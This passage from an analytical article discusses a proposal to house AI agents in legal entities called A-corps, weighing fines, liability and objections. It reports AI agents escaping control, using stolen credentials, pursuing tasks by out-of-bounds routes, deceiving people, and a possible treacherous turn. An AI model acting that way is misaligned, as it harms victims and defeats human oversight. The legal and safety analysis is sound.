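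Thick identity would come from scarce resources. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, and AI systems would hold both through A-corps. An AI manager that gave its key to a system with different goals could lose everything the A-corp owned, so it would have good reason to share full control only with systems it expected to pursue the same goals, and to give others limited permissions.

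In one of the paper's examples, a copy of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul controls the A-corp, and another copy is trying to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second look up taxi prices but not buy plane tickets. If it misjudged the other copy and shared the key, the two would race to spend the A-corp's money and soon use it up. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps will be those whose managers have compatible goals. A fine would then set back the goals of the systems that could have prevented the offence.

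The proposal also addresses agents that escape. An escaped copy of a model's weights can't do anything until somebody runs it, and without an A-corp it would be "effectively unbanked". Companies that sell computing power would prefer customers whose contracts a court can enforce.

This may not work if an agent can steal what it would otherwise have to buy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, and a system that can break into computers may also be able to run on them. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect some businesses to prefer anonymous customers.

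Fines also deter an A-corp only to the extent that it has assets to lose. Suppose an A-corp with €1,000 could gain €50,000 by fraud and has an even chance of being caught. If a court would take back the €50,000 and seize its other assets, the fraud still gains €24,500 on average. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly to encourage people to use A-corps, so the owner's own savings would normally be safe. They would let courts pursue owners who gave an A-corp too little money or used it to conceal fraud, and they are open to removing limited liability altogether.

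Finally, selection takes time. It might suit an AI system that manages a warehouse for years, but a sub-agent that exists for four minutes will probably be gone before a fine has any effect. A-corps that fail because they chose the wrong managers may also harm other people in the process. Nobody has tried the scheme. The closest legal precedents are laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise organisations governed by software, but these were written for blockchain projects.

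### Objections to the A-corp

The most obvious objection is that fines deter people because people fear losing things, whereas AI systems may fear nothing. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. A system that pursues a goal will tend to change course when fines make one route more expensive, whether or not it feels anything. They have built an online simulation where readers can see how language models respond to different legal penalties.

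This answers the objection about anthropomorphism, but a model that responds sensibly to penalties in a simulation may still not do so halfway through a long task. AISI's agents kept trying to solve their challenge, even by routes that were plainly out of bounds.

Another objection is that an A-corp could help an AI system accumulate power for a *treacherous turn*, in which the system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to rebel. Arbel and colleagues answer that the system would seek resources anyway, and that courts could see and confiscate those held by an A-corp. A lawful way to pursue its goals would also make rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that benefited from a stable legal order would have reason to help stop it. They concede that A-corps can't solve the problem alone. Confiscation works only while the courts are stronger than the A-corp, and the other A-corps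 might not resist if the same few models ran most of them.

Successful A-corps could also come to own much of the economy and leave humans with little influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, a few AI companies might receive most of the profits. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors or limit an A-corp's size until it had earned trust. But people who have lost their economic power may also lose the political power to insist on these measures, and the reply mostly assumes that they would keep it.

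### Keeping the duties with people

Other legal scholars would avoid these problems by giving AI systems no legal standing. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties "among human beings" when AI systems cause harm. They report several related positions:

- Maarten Herbosch argues that agents' limited abilities and need for constant human consultation weaken the case for treating them as legal persons.
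- Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial systems already constrain agents considerably, and that responsibility should remain with people and the companies that deploy them.
- Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime.

Arbel and colleagues consider Herbosch's point out of date, since agents now complete long tasks with little help. Contrary to LoPucki, they argue that A-corps would make crime harder by forcing agents to identify themselves. LoPucki also worries that algorithmic companies would move to the countries with the weakest rules. In response, Arbel and colleagues suggest that large countries could require registration from anyone who wants access to their markets or computing power.

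The incidents of 2026 are a reason to leave the duties with people, at least for now. AISI never told its agents to deceive anyone, but it lists steps it could have taken, such as restricting internet access, monitoring the runs live and checking that the tasks were solvable. OpenAI also missed chances to stop its agents. In each case, a human organisation was well placed to reduce the risk, and liability would have given it a stronger reason to do so.

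Arbel and colleagues are right that liability can't make a person take a precaution that doesn't exist, but it can still affect whether that person runs the agent. Suppose each agent earns its deployer €30 a year and causes an average of €50 in damage that no precaution would prevent. A deployer that has to pay for the damage will stop running the agents, and the public will be better off. Until then, the victims get compensation, without anyone having to determine where one agent ends and the next begins.

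This approach becomes harder to apply as agents act for longer with less supervision. If someone leaves an agent in charge of a small business for ten years, the agent may control far more money than its owner has elsewhere. An A-corp would keep that money in one place where a court could reach it. But an ordinary company with a human director could do much the same, and the director would have a personal reason to pay attention.

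An agent that has escaped everyone's control is a problem under either approach. It has no owner who can restrain it, and if it has found its own computing power, it has no A-corp account for a court to seize. Victims may still have a claim against the company that let it escape. But to stop the agent, they need the help of whoever owns the computers it is running on, and they can't identify those owners from an ID that names its original deployer.
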